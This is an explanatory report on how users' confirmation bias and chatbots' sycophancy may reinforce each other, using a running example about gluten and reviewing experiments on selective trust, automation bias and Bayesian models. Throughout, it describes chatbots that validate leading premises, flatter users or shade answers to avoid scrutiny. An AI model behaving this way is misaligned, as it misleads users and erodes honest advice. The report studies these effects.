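# Feedback loops between human cognitive bias and AI outputs, and how selective trust reinforces itself

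## What is the feedback loop between a user's bias and an AI's answers?

People tend to accept information that fits what they already believe. Chatbots and other AI systems learn from human text and ratings, and they often generate answers that agree with the user. Some researchers suspect that these two tendencies reinforce each other. An agreeable answer strengthens the user's belief, and the stronger belief leads the user to ask a more one-sided question, which gets another agreeable answer. The user's trust in the system may grow along with the belief, because the system keeps seeming right.

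Suppose Ruth often feels bloated in the afternoon and suspects bread. She asks a chatbot, "Why does gluten make me bloated?" The question assumes that gluten is the cause. The chatbot returns three paragraphs on how gluten can upset digestion, with one line near the end about stress and large meals. Ruth reads the paragraphs as an explanation of her own case and ignores the line about other causes. She is now more certain that bread is the problem, and she thinks more highly of the chatbot because it seemed to understand her at once. The next day she asks it whether gluten could be causing her headaches too.

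Ruth may be right, since gluten does make some people ill. But her confidence rose even though nothing in the exchange tested her suspicion.

Her story has five links:

1. The user words a question.
2. The AI system answers it.
3. The user accepts or rejects the answer.
4. The user's belief changes, and so does their trust in the system.
5. The changed belief shapes the next question, or the user's reaction shapes the next model.

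### How the question leans

Ruth brings confirmation bias to the chatbot. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor what one already believes. People mostly do this without realizing it, unlike a lawyer who deliberately builds a one-sided case. They also do it when they have no personal stake in the answer.

Confirmation bias takes three forms: selective search, interpretation and weighting of evidence (Martínez and Martínez, 2026, *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*). Ruth's search was selective when she asked about gluten instead of asking what causes bloating. Her interpretation was selective when she read general remarks about digestion as a finding about herself. She also gave almost no weight to the line on stress. Selective search overlaps with what media researchers call selective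 exposure, which is choosing sources or wording questions so that mostly agreeable information comes back.

Confirmation bias requires an existing belief. If Ruth had suspected nothing until the chatbot's first answer suggested gluten, anchoring might explain why the idea stuck. Anchoring is the disproportionate influence of whatever information comes first, even when that information is arbitrary. The two biases can look identical afterwards, because in both cases a person clings to an early idea. Martínez and Martínez therefore want researchers to record what people suspect before showing them the cue that might sway them, a precaution that also applies to studies of chatbots.

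### Why the answer agrees

The second link depends on the AI system. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Most researchers use the word for a pattern in the output, without implying a motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed widely about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

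The review sorts those behaviours by whether the answer favours the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone and omission. "You're right, it's the gluten" would be open agreement with a position, and "You clearly know your own body" would be open flattery of a person. The chatbot gave Ruth a subtler answer, explaining how gluten causes bloating without pointing out that she had not established that it caused hers. Ye and colleagues count an uncorrected premise as sycophancy too, and note that a leading question can be enough to produce it.

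Training is part of the explanation. Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score samples of the model's answers, and developers use the scores to tune the model towards answers people prefer. These raters have confirmation bias like everyone else. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that a chatbot can learn this way to validate beliefs simply because validation feels good to the raters.

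Ruth can work out how much an agreeable answer should change her confidence by using the likelihood ratio, the standard tool, which Nickerson describes. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the chatbot would support the gluten theory 95% of the time if gluten were the cause, and 90% of the time if it were not. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so if Ruth started at even odds, the answer should raise her confidence from 50% to about 51%. But if she takes the chatbot for an independent adviser that would support a wrong theory only 30% of the time, she will use a ratio of about 3.2 and end up at 76%.

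That arithmetic holds even if Ruth is unbiased, because she reasons correctly from a mistaken view of where the answer came from. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) builds its theory on the same point, that an agreeable system can distort belief through the evidence it selects, even for a user with no confirmation bias. So the loop may have two causes, the user's bias and the AI's selection of evidence, and finding that people grow more certain isn't enough to tell which one was responsible.

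### When the AI disagrees

Understanding the third link requires distinguishing trust from reliance, which people mix up in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, measured by how far a person's decision follows the AI's advice. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, 2022) places reliance on a spectrum from outright rejection to blind acceptance. Trust and reliance often differ. For example, someone may rely on a system they distrust because it saves time, one of several such reasons given in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

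Agreement between a user and an AI does not show reliance either. Ruth believed the gluten theory before she asked the chatbot, so her believing it afterwards does not show whether the chatbot influenced her. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this objection to studies that only count matching answers. Many experiments avoid this problem by having people decide once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice. Advice that matches the first judgement is called congruent advice.

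Selective trust means trusting an AI system more, or only, when its output agrees with one's own view. It leads to selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it matches one's beliefs or stereotypes. Researchers have found evidence of selective trust, but an older literature describes automation bias, which looks very similar to an observer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

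Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that an error counts as automation bias only if contradicting information was available. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction with no sign that anything is wrong has made an error, but not a biased one. The paper also separates a weak form, in which the user never checks the available evidence, from a strong form, in which the user looks at it and follows the machine anyway. Suppose Ruth's food diary records bloating on plenty of days without bread. Following the chatbot without checking the diary fits the weak form, and reading the diary but still following the chatbot fits the strong one.

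It also fits selective trust, because the chatbot gave the answer she wanted. We could only tell which it is if the chatbot had disagreed with her, for example by replying that gluten was an unlikely cause and that she should look at the size of her lunches.

| Tendency | The AI's answer agrees with the user | The AI's answer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The user follows it | The user follows it and gives up their own view |
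| Selective trust | The user follows it and trusts the system more | The user keeps their own view and trusts the system less |
| Algorithm aversion | The user gives it little weight | The user gives it little weight |

The table includes algorithm aversion, the habit of discounting automated advice even where it beats human judgement, because people show that tendency too. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) draw the same contrast for frontline public officials. Automation bias would lead officials to neglect evidence from outside the computer, while confirmation bias would lead them to stick to the conclusion they preferred.

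The difference affects whether a correction breaks the loop. A user with pure automation bias would leave the loop after one accurate correction. Under selective trust, Ruth trusts the system somewhat less after it corrects her, and she may reword the question or try another chatbot. But a sycophantic system seldom corrects anyone, so the two tendencies will mostly produce the same behaviour in ordinary use.

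The fourth link connects belief to trust. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this link mathematically, with a user who revises their estimates of how likely the claim is and how sycophantic the chatbot is after every answer.

### Three loops at three speeds

The fifth link can close in at least three ways, each with its own carrier, although writers on this subject often describe a single feedback loop.

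The conversation loop runs through the text of the chat, without changing the model itself. A chatbot generates each reply from everything written so far, so Ruth's growing certainty helps shape the next answer. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) distinguish four pathways of influence. The user's and chatbot's messages can influence each other, and each party's earlier messages can also influence its own later ones. A chatbot that has endorsed the gluten theory in its second reply may keep endorsing it for consistency, whatever Ruth types.

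The personal loop runs over weeks or months of one person's use. Ruth comes back with a firmer belief and a better opinion of the chatbot, and the chatbot's stored memory can also preserve her belief between conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all retain information from past conversations, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an analysis of donated ChatGPT histories, found that the system initiated far more memory updates than users did. Ruth's suspicion might be stored as "user is sensitive to gluten". When she asks about tiredness in March, the chatbot bases its answer on that assumption. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn that a mistaken assumption can persist across sessions just as a useful preference does.

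This loop could also create an echo chamber, a setting in which a person meets mainly their own views. One user and one chatbot may be enough to form one, although the term usually brings to mind a crowd of like-minded people. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, worry that long histories and memory features blur the line between fitting an answer to a person and merely agreeing with them.

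The training loop is slower and affects all users at once. Ruth gives her gluten answer a thumbs-up, and the developer may use that rating, along with many others, to train the next model. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle for recommender systems, the algorithms that suggest videos, products or routes. Users' choices become training data, the trained system influences their later choices, and those choices feed the next round of training. A chatbot is unlikely to learn Ruth's theory about bread from her rating. But it could learn from millions of such ratings that users approve of agreement, and it would then also tend to agree with users who have never thought about gluten.

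Evidence for one of these loops doesn't establish another. For example, a chatbot might become more agreeable over a long conversation even if each new model is less sycophantic than the last.

Earlier worries about search engines and social media feeds focused on filter bubbles. A filter bubble is the narrow view of the world that a person gets when an algorithm learns their preferences and stops showing them much else. Researchers dispute how far such bubbles exist. Pedreschi and colleagues write that recommendations may amplify filter bubbles, but acknowledge that the field has yet to establish whether recommenders make such outcomes worse or milder. Unlike a feed, which mainly selects and orders existing items, a chatbot writes its own answers and can fit them to the user's latest objection. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this could strengthen the feedback loop.

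### What counts as a loop

Calling this a loop is a stronger claim than calling it an influence. To show a loop, a researcher has to show that every link holds, that the output of one round enters the next, and that the next round enlarges the effect. An experiment in which leading questions produce leading answers covers only the second link, and one in which people prefer advice that matches their views covers only the third, so neither shows a full loop. The same standard applies to experiments on whether AI amplifies human bias.

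Enlargement is the easiest requirement to overlook, because a circular process can also die down. Suppose one exchange raises Ruth's confidence by an amount x, and each later round adds a fraction g of what the previous round added. The total increase is x + gx + g²x + ..., which equals x/(1 − g) when g is below 1. If g is 0.1, the loop adds only 11% to the initial increase. If g is 0.5, the loop doubles it. If g is 1 or more, every round adds at least as much as the last, until Ruth reaches complete certainty. Mehta and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of time, saying that influence builds up if each message's effect lasts longer than the wait for the next such message, and fades if the effect wears off sooner. Li and colleagues note that media researchers who study "reinforcing spirals", in which people's views affect what they watch and what they watch affects their views,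 also hold that the process does not always escalate.

Ruth might also have talked herself into the gluten theory anyway, using the chatbot only as a sounding board. Mehta and colleagues take this possibility seriously for delusions, since radio and television have long supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. The order of messages provides some evidence. If the chatbot's statements predict what a user will write next better than the user's own history does, influence is at least possible. A third factor could still drive both, such as a bad week that makes Ruth more anxious and her questions more leading. The cleanest test is to change the chatbot's answers for some users but not others, and follow both groups through several rounds.

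Researchers have few of the records they need to study the training loop. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, they would need to know, for each cycle, what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Most available data cover only the users' choices, and the platforms that hold the rest rarely publish it.

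## Do people trust AI advice more when it agrees with them?

In most experiments, people trust AI advice more when it agrees with them, though usually by a modest amount, and one large group of civil servants showed no such preference. These experiments test the third link of the loop, where the user accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Guidance from Health Education England, formerly the training body of England's National Health Service, describes two habits that could produce this preference in clinicians. They may accept AI output uncritically when it agrees with their intuition, or they may show what the guidance calls rejection bias, dismissing the output without proper thought when it contradicts their intuition. Either habit would create a gap in trust between agreeable and disagreeable advice, so the gap does not reveal which habit caused it.

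### Trust among police officers and psychologists

Selten and colleagues measured trust directly, as an attitude. They collected 294 responses from 124 Dutch police officers, who each read up to three written scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and had to help close off the area around the crime. Each scenario had a map with two places where the officer could go. The researchers had learned from earlier interviews which place would look right to the police. Cash-machine robbers, for instance, nearly always escape by highway in fast cars. A mock AI system recommended one of the two places at random.

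The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. When the AI gave no explanation, the average was 5.26 for recommendations that fitted police intuition and 4.73 for those that went against it. Over the whole experiment, the difference was about 0.38 of a point (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Even recommendations that went against intuition scored above the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they write that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought".

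Officers given unexplained advice that agreed with them also trusted technology in general more than those given unexplained advice that disagreed with them, by a little under 0.6 of a point. The researchers consider this difference too small to matter and suggest that the advice itself may have caused it. But it is about as large as the effect they were looking for, so chance differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

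The officers' choices are harder to interpret than their trust ratings. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, with each extra point of trust multiplying the odds by about 1.3, a result that only just reached statistical significance. But an officer who followed a recommendation may have made the same choice without it. The researchers ran a group with no AI recommendation, which could have shown how often this happened, but excluded it from the analysis because it could not test their preregistered hypotheses. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that officers trust AI advice selectively, but only weak evidence that they follow it selectively.

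In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental health professionals and psychology students used a mock AI triage system to assess patients described in short vignettes. The study compared the AI's advice with each participant's own first diagnosis, rather than with what the profession would expect. Participants trusted and accepted the system's recommendations more when these matched that diagnosis. Those who claimed greater expertise were more sceptical of advice that departed from their judgement.

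That scepticism may be sensible if the expertise is real, since an expert has more reason to trust their own diagnosis over a machine's. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which built on the method, describes the outcome, here called "accepted", as participants' self-reported likelihood of accepting the AI's prediction. This is an intention, which falls somewhere between trusting the advice and following it.

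### Whether explanations help

Selten and colleagues tested whether explaining advice increases trust in it, as it should if people distrust advice because they can't see the reasons for it. They added an explanation to some of the recommendations, such as that robbery suspects often flee by highway, but this had no significant effect on the officers' trust. Explanations may have helped with advice the officers disagreed with, where average trust rose from 4.73 to 4.98, while trust in advice they agreed with stayed about the same. But with so few officers, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

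Other groups responded differently. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, explanations that combined text with visuals raised retired police officers' stated trust without improving their decisions. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that explanations of any kind increased both trust and trust-related behaviour among people using digital public services. They suggest that citizens may simply appreciate the government's effort to explain. Citizens may also have had no professional judgement for the explanations to overcome. That would reconcile this result with the police experiment, but none of these studies tested the idea.

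### Decisions about teachers

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) recorded decisions instead of attitudes. In its three Dutch experiments, participants sat on an imaginary school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a personnel officer's short written assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. All were told that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the assessment.

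Few participants followed the score when choosing which teacher to dismiss. In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did so when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% for the algorithm and 9.5% for the consultants. Neither difference was significant, so participants showed no significant sign of deferring more to the algorithm.

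The second experiment also tested selective adherence. The lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected participants to find a low score more convincing when it matched a negative stereotype. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the lowest scorer when she was called El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch name. The difference was significant on the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance (p = 0.04), but not on the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.08).

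A repeat of the experiment included 1,345 civil servants, 1,203 of them of Dutch descent. The table gives the share of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan-Dutch name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
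| Civil servants | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Almost all of the citizens' bias appeared when they thought the advice came from human consultants. When they thought it came from an algorithm, the gap between the two names was one percentage point. The gaps for the algorithm and the consultants did not differ significantly (p = 0.15), and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both sources. That is a fair reading of the whole experiment, but the algorithm results alone provide very little evidence that it occurs with AI. Selten and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that decision-makers are more likely to trust AI recommendations that fit their stereotypes.

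Another problem is that El Amrani always had the lowest score. Some participants may have dismissed her out of prejudice, regardless of her score, and the experiment can't distinguish them from those who found the score more believable because of her name.

The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants (4.8% vs. 8.6%). They were also less likely to dismiss El Amrani than to dismiss a teacher with a Dutch name, which is the reverse of selective adherence as the researchers defined it.

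The survey's timing probably matters. It went out in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud. When the researchers asked for an example of an algorithm in government, a third of the civil servants named this one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination. They cite as support that the reluctance to follow the algorithm was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms.

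The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought they ought to give, particularly as the survey panel had links to the government, and the experiment can't rule this out. If the scandal did change their judgement, selective adherence is more a habit that people can suppress when they know what to look for than a fixed feature of human thinking. The researchers surveyed the civil servants only once, so we don't know how long that vigilance lasts.

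### When the person and the AI are both wrong

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as following an AI when it is right and disregarding it when it is wrong. Selective trust undermines both, because a person may reject correct advice that contradicts them and accept incorrect advice that repeats their own mistake. Rosbach and colleagues studied the second case, which they call false confirmation.

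The participants were 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with a real AI model's prediction on the screen. These estimates matter because genetic tests on a tumour need a minimum share of tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates that share, the test may miss a mutation.

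The first result was that the further the AI's prediction lay from a pathologist's original estimate, the further the final estimate lay from the AI's. Each extra percentage point of disagreement added about 0.61 of a point to the final distance. This looks like selective trust but need not be. Suppose a pathologist always gives the AI a weight w and their own first estimate the rest:

final estimate = w × AI's prediction + (1 − w) × first estimate

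The final distance from the AI is then (1 − w) times the original disagreement. Someone who gives the AI a weight of 0.39 on every image, no matter how far its prediction is from their own, will produce a slope of exactly 0.61.

Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and estimated the weights separately, using only cases in which the first and final estimates were both off by more than five percentage points. When the AI's prediction was close to the pathologist's first estimate and wrong in the same direction, the prediction had a weight of 0.60 and the first estimate 0.25. When the two were more than 15 points apart, the prediction had a weight of 0.43 and the first estimate 0.47. The pathologists' average confidence in their wrong answers was also higher when the AI was close to their first estimate, at 3.87 out of 5, than when it was far away, at 3.24.

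However, the choice of cases could have produced some of this difference. For example, a pathologist might first estimate 20% when the true figure is 50% and the AI correctly predicts 50%. If she adopts the AI's figure, her final answer is right and the case drops out of the analysis, but if she stays near 20%, the case remains. The remaining disagreements therefore include too many people who ignored the AI. In the agreement group the AI was always wrong, so cases in which people followed it stayed in the analysis. This would make the AI look more influential in the agreement group even if agreement had no effect. The higher confidence also has another possible explanation, since images on which the pathologist and the AI give similar estimates may look easier.

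Pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure, although Rosbach and colleagues had predicted that they would cling more tightly to their first impressions. For half the images, a ten-second timer ran down and the picture blurred before it ended. With the timer, pathologists moved on average 55% of the way to the AI's prediction, compared with 49% without it. The slope also fell from 0.65 to 0.56, which the researchers interpret as automation bias overtaking confirmation bias. By the formula above, though, a higher constant weight on the AI would also lower the slope, so it is unclear whether the timer made pathologists less selective.

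### Chatbots from the other side

In politics, trust can depend on whether the adviser seems to share a person's views, as well as on whether the person agrees with the advice. A voter may distrust a chatbot because it seems biased toward the other side, even if they agree with its answer.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on the same OpenAI model. One searched left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other had the equivalent right-leaning setup. Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots, with four headlines each. In the second, 293 people picked one chatbot and used it throughout. Participants saw examples of the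 outlets each chatbot would search, but neither chatbot was labeled liberal or conservative.

The chatbots' verdicts moved people considerably, including when they were wrong. The table shows the average change in trust in a headline.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
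| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose more when the chatbot was on the participant's political side, but the researchers describe the effect as negligible. The effect was clearer for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. For a headline four points from the participant's position on a seven-point scale, each extra point of distance between the participant and the chatbot lowers the change in trust by about 0.1 in the fitted model. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived politics had no detectable effect.

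So people did accept corrections from the other side, which counts against a strong version of selective trust. The study's design makes this less surprising. Both chatbots had to cite independent fact-checkers where possible and were right about most headlines, so the opposing chatbot seldom argued for the opposing side's version of the facts. The researchers also measured trust in the headline, which is closer to reliance on the chatbot than to trust in it. Someone could dislike the right-leaning chatbot and still believe it about a particular headline.

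People were more partisan when choosing a chatbot than when listening to one. In the second study, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Users of X show a similar partisan preference when choosing between the chatbots Grok and Perplexity. Selective exposure may therefore matter more here than selective trust, since people who never use the other side's chatbot can't be persuaded by it. For correct verdicts, trust changed slightly more in the second study than in the first, but the second study involved different people, who had chosen their chatbot, so the comparison does not show that a like-minded chatbot is more convincing.

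*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a larger political effect by changing what people believed about a single chatbot. Its 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. One group read nothing beforehand, one read that AI systems in general can be biased, and two read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The stronger of these two warnings also described political donations and remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds over three rounds of conversation.

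With no warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong warning it fell by 0.86, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%. The general warning about bias made no detectable difference, so people were put off by the thought of a hostile bias rather than an imperfect machine. The share of people who abandoned their view entirely dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%.

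The conversations may help explain this result. People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued back more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison take as a sign of motivated reasoning, where people look for reasons to defend the conclusion they prefer. These participants also reported slightly less trust in AI chatbots in general and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

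Even so, most of the persuasion survived the warning. ChatGPT openly disagreed with every participant and still moved them by almost a full point after a warning designed to discredit it. If selective trust alone had governed their responses, they would not have moved at all. Differences in design also help reconcile the two political experiments. He and colleagues had participants judge recent headlines and left them to infer each chatbot's politics from a list of news outlets. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were defending opinions they already held, and were told outright that the chatbot leaned against them.

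### What a single encounter can show

Several of these experiments randomly assigned participants to the agreeable or disagreeable condition, which allows causal conclusions. When Selten and colleagues switched the recommended location, trust changed. Without random assignment, the cause of a link between agreement and trust is unclear. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians chose radiotherapy doses for past cancer patients, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. The closer a clinician's final dose was to the AI's, the more they said they trusted that recommendation, with correlations of 0.59 for lung cancer and 0.70 for liver cancer.

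These clinicians may have moved towards the AI's dose because they trusted the AI. They may instead have trusted it because it recommended roughly the dose they already had in mind. A plainly good recommendation would also lead to both trust and agreement, without either causing the other. Trusting an adviser more for agreeing is not always a mistake, since agreement can be evidence of accuracy.

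Random assignment alone does not show how trust builds over time. The police officers saw up to three scenarios, and the economics conversations lasted three rounds, but nobody tracked whether trust gained from one agreeable answer made people more accepting of the next. In the earlier sum, these experiments help estimate x, the effect of the first exchange, but not g, the fraction that carries over. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest by recording a drop in willingness to use AI again, but they did not follow up to see whether participants stayed away.

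Repeated use might make trust less selective. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people who work with a reliable system for long enough may come to defer to it more generally, as pilots have with their instruments. Automation bias would then gradually replace selective trust, and users would start to accept the system's advice even when it contradicts them.

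## How can trust based on agreement reinforce itself?

A user who cannot check an AI system's answers can still judge the system by how often it agrees with her. If she is usually right, a system that agrees with her is probably right too, so each agreement is a reason to trust it more. The added trust makes its next answer more persuasive. This can happen even if she reasons correctly.

### A calculation with invented numbers

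Suppose Ruth is 80% sure that bread makes her bloated. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time, by chance). Her trust in the chatbot is the probability she gives to it being reliable.

A reliable chatbot would agree with her if her theory is true and the chatbot is right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or if her theory is false and the chatbot is wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). It would agree 74% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin-flipper. One agreement would raise her trust from 50% to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%, and her belief in the bread theory from 80% to about 90%. One disagreement would instead lower her trust to about 34% and her belief to about 63%.

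Because a disagreement lowers Ruth's trust more than an agreement raises it, a chatbot that answered by coin flip would tend to lose her trust. A chatbot that always agrees avoids those losses. If it endorses five separate claims that she holds at 80%, her trust in it reaches about 88%, even though its answers carry no information. Its endorsement of a sixth such claim would then raise her belief in that claim from 80% to about 96%, whereas the first endorsement raised her belief only to 90%.

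The more confident she already is in a claim, the more her trust rises when the chatbot agrees. If she were only 50% sure, she would learn nothing about the chatbot from its agreement, because both types would agree half the time. If she is 80% sure, agreement raises her trust from 50% to 60%, and if she is 99% sure, it raises her trust to 64%. With that added trust, the chatbot's next agreement increases her confidence more than it otherwise would.

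Ruth has not yet considered that the chatbot might agree with everything. Suppose she now does, and gives that possibility a probability of 10% and each of the other two 45%.

| Agreements so far | Trust if she ignores sycophancy | Next agreement lifts an 80% belief to | Trust if she considers sycophancy | Probability that it always agrees | Next agreement lifts an 80% belief to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
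| 0 | 50% | 90% | 45% | 10% | 89% |
| 5 | 88% | 96% | 47% | 47% | 87% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 18% | 82% | 82% |

With this small suspicion, her trust peaks at about 54% after three agreements and then falls. After five, the chatbot is as likely to be a flatterer as a reliable adviser, and after ten, its agreement counts for only two percentage points. Suspecting sycophancy therefore weakens the spiral. But a single disagreement would rule out a chatbot that always agrees, so one that flatters her most of the time would be harder to detect.

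### Judging advisers without knowing the answers

People seem to judge advisers in roughly this way. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, flashed two boxes of dots on a screen for 160 milliseconds and asked participants which held more. Participants answered, rated their confidence, heard a virtual adviser's opinion and answered again. The advisers had photographs and recorded human voices, so the results may not carry over fully to chatbots.

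In the second of their three experiments, 46 people each met four advisers, one for each combination of accuracy (about 80% or 60%) and agreement with the participant (about 80% or 60%). Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The other half got no feedback, and their trust ratings rose with how often an adviser agreed with them, with no detectable effect of accuracy. The adviser with low accuracy and high agreement agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong than when the participant was right, so its agreement should have made people a little less confident.

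Participants distinguished accurate advisers from inaccurate ones better in their behaviour than in their ratings. Even without feedback, accurate advisers changed participants' answers somewhat more than inaccurate ones did, although agreement had a larger effect. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people use their own confidence in place of feedback. When you are sure of your answer, an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, but when you are guessing, you learn little about the adviser from their disagreement.

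Their third experiment tested this on 48 people, with advisers who were equally accurate and agreed equally often overall. Without feedback, people placed more trust in an adviser who agreed with them mainly when they were confident than in one whose agreement was unrelated to their confidence. With feedback, they placed less trust in that adviser than in one who agreed mainly when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

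Ruth's calculation also assumed that a chatbot reliable on one topic is reliable on the next. People make a similar assumption about each other. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found that participants thought people who shared their politics were better at unrelated tasks, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate.

Agreement can also suggest that an adviser is poorly informed. Ruth's questions had yes-or-no answers, but if she asks for an estimate, a poorly informed adviser has little reason to depart from what everyone expects. Its honest answers therefore stay close to her own guess, while a well-informed adviser surprises her more often. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show mathematically that in that case, a company wanting its model to look more reliable than it is would have the model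 exaggerate by moving its answers away from what the user expects.

The incentive can reverse if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones. Checking hurts a company with a weak model, because the model's answers tend to be further from the truth. The company therefore does better by keeping some answers close to the user's view, where she is less likely to check. Users who check only what surprises them could therefore encourage the agreement that reassures them. Cheng and Reshidi's result is purely theoretical, and assumes that users know the company's policy and draw the right conclusions from it.

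### Examples drawn from the user's own theory

So far the chatbot has only agreed or disagreed. Real chatbots also supply examples and arguments, which can mislead a user even if her trust in the chatbot never changes. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths analyse this case using a Bayesian user, who revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicts the new evidence. Their argument has four steps:

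1. The user sees some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀).
2. She picks one hypothesis, h*, with a chance equal to the probability she gives it, and tells the chatbot.
3. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and draw its next example, d₁, from the world. A sycophantic one draws d₁ from the examples that would be typical if h* were true.
4. She updates her beliefs as if d₁ had come from the world.

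Suppose 100 people like Ruth each think there is a 70% chance that bread causes their bloating and a 30% chance that large lunches do. The chatbot tells each of them about one other sufferer. Such a report points to bread 80% of the time if bread is the cause, and 30% of the time if large lunches are.

By the second step, 70 people say bread and 30 say lunches. A sycophantic chatbot gives a report pointing to bread to 65 people, 56 who said bread and 9 who said lunches, and their belief that bread is the cause rises to about 86%. The other 35 get a report pointing to lunches, and their belief falls to 40%. The average across all 100 people is still exactly 70%. Honest reports would have moved it to about 77% if bread were the cause and 54% if it were not.

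The average doesn't move because the chatbot's examples arrive in the proportions that users already expected. The chance of a particular example is the sum of p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀) over all the hypotheses a user might state. That sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel, and the average of p(h | d₀, d₁) equals p(h | d₀).

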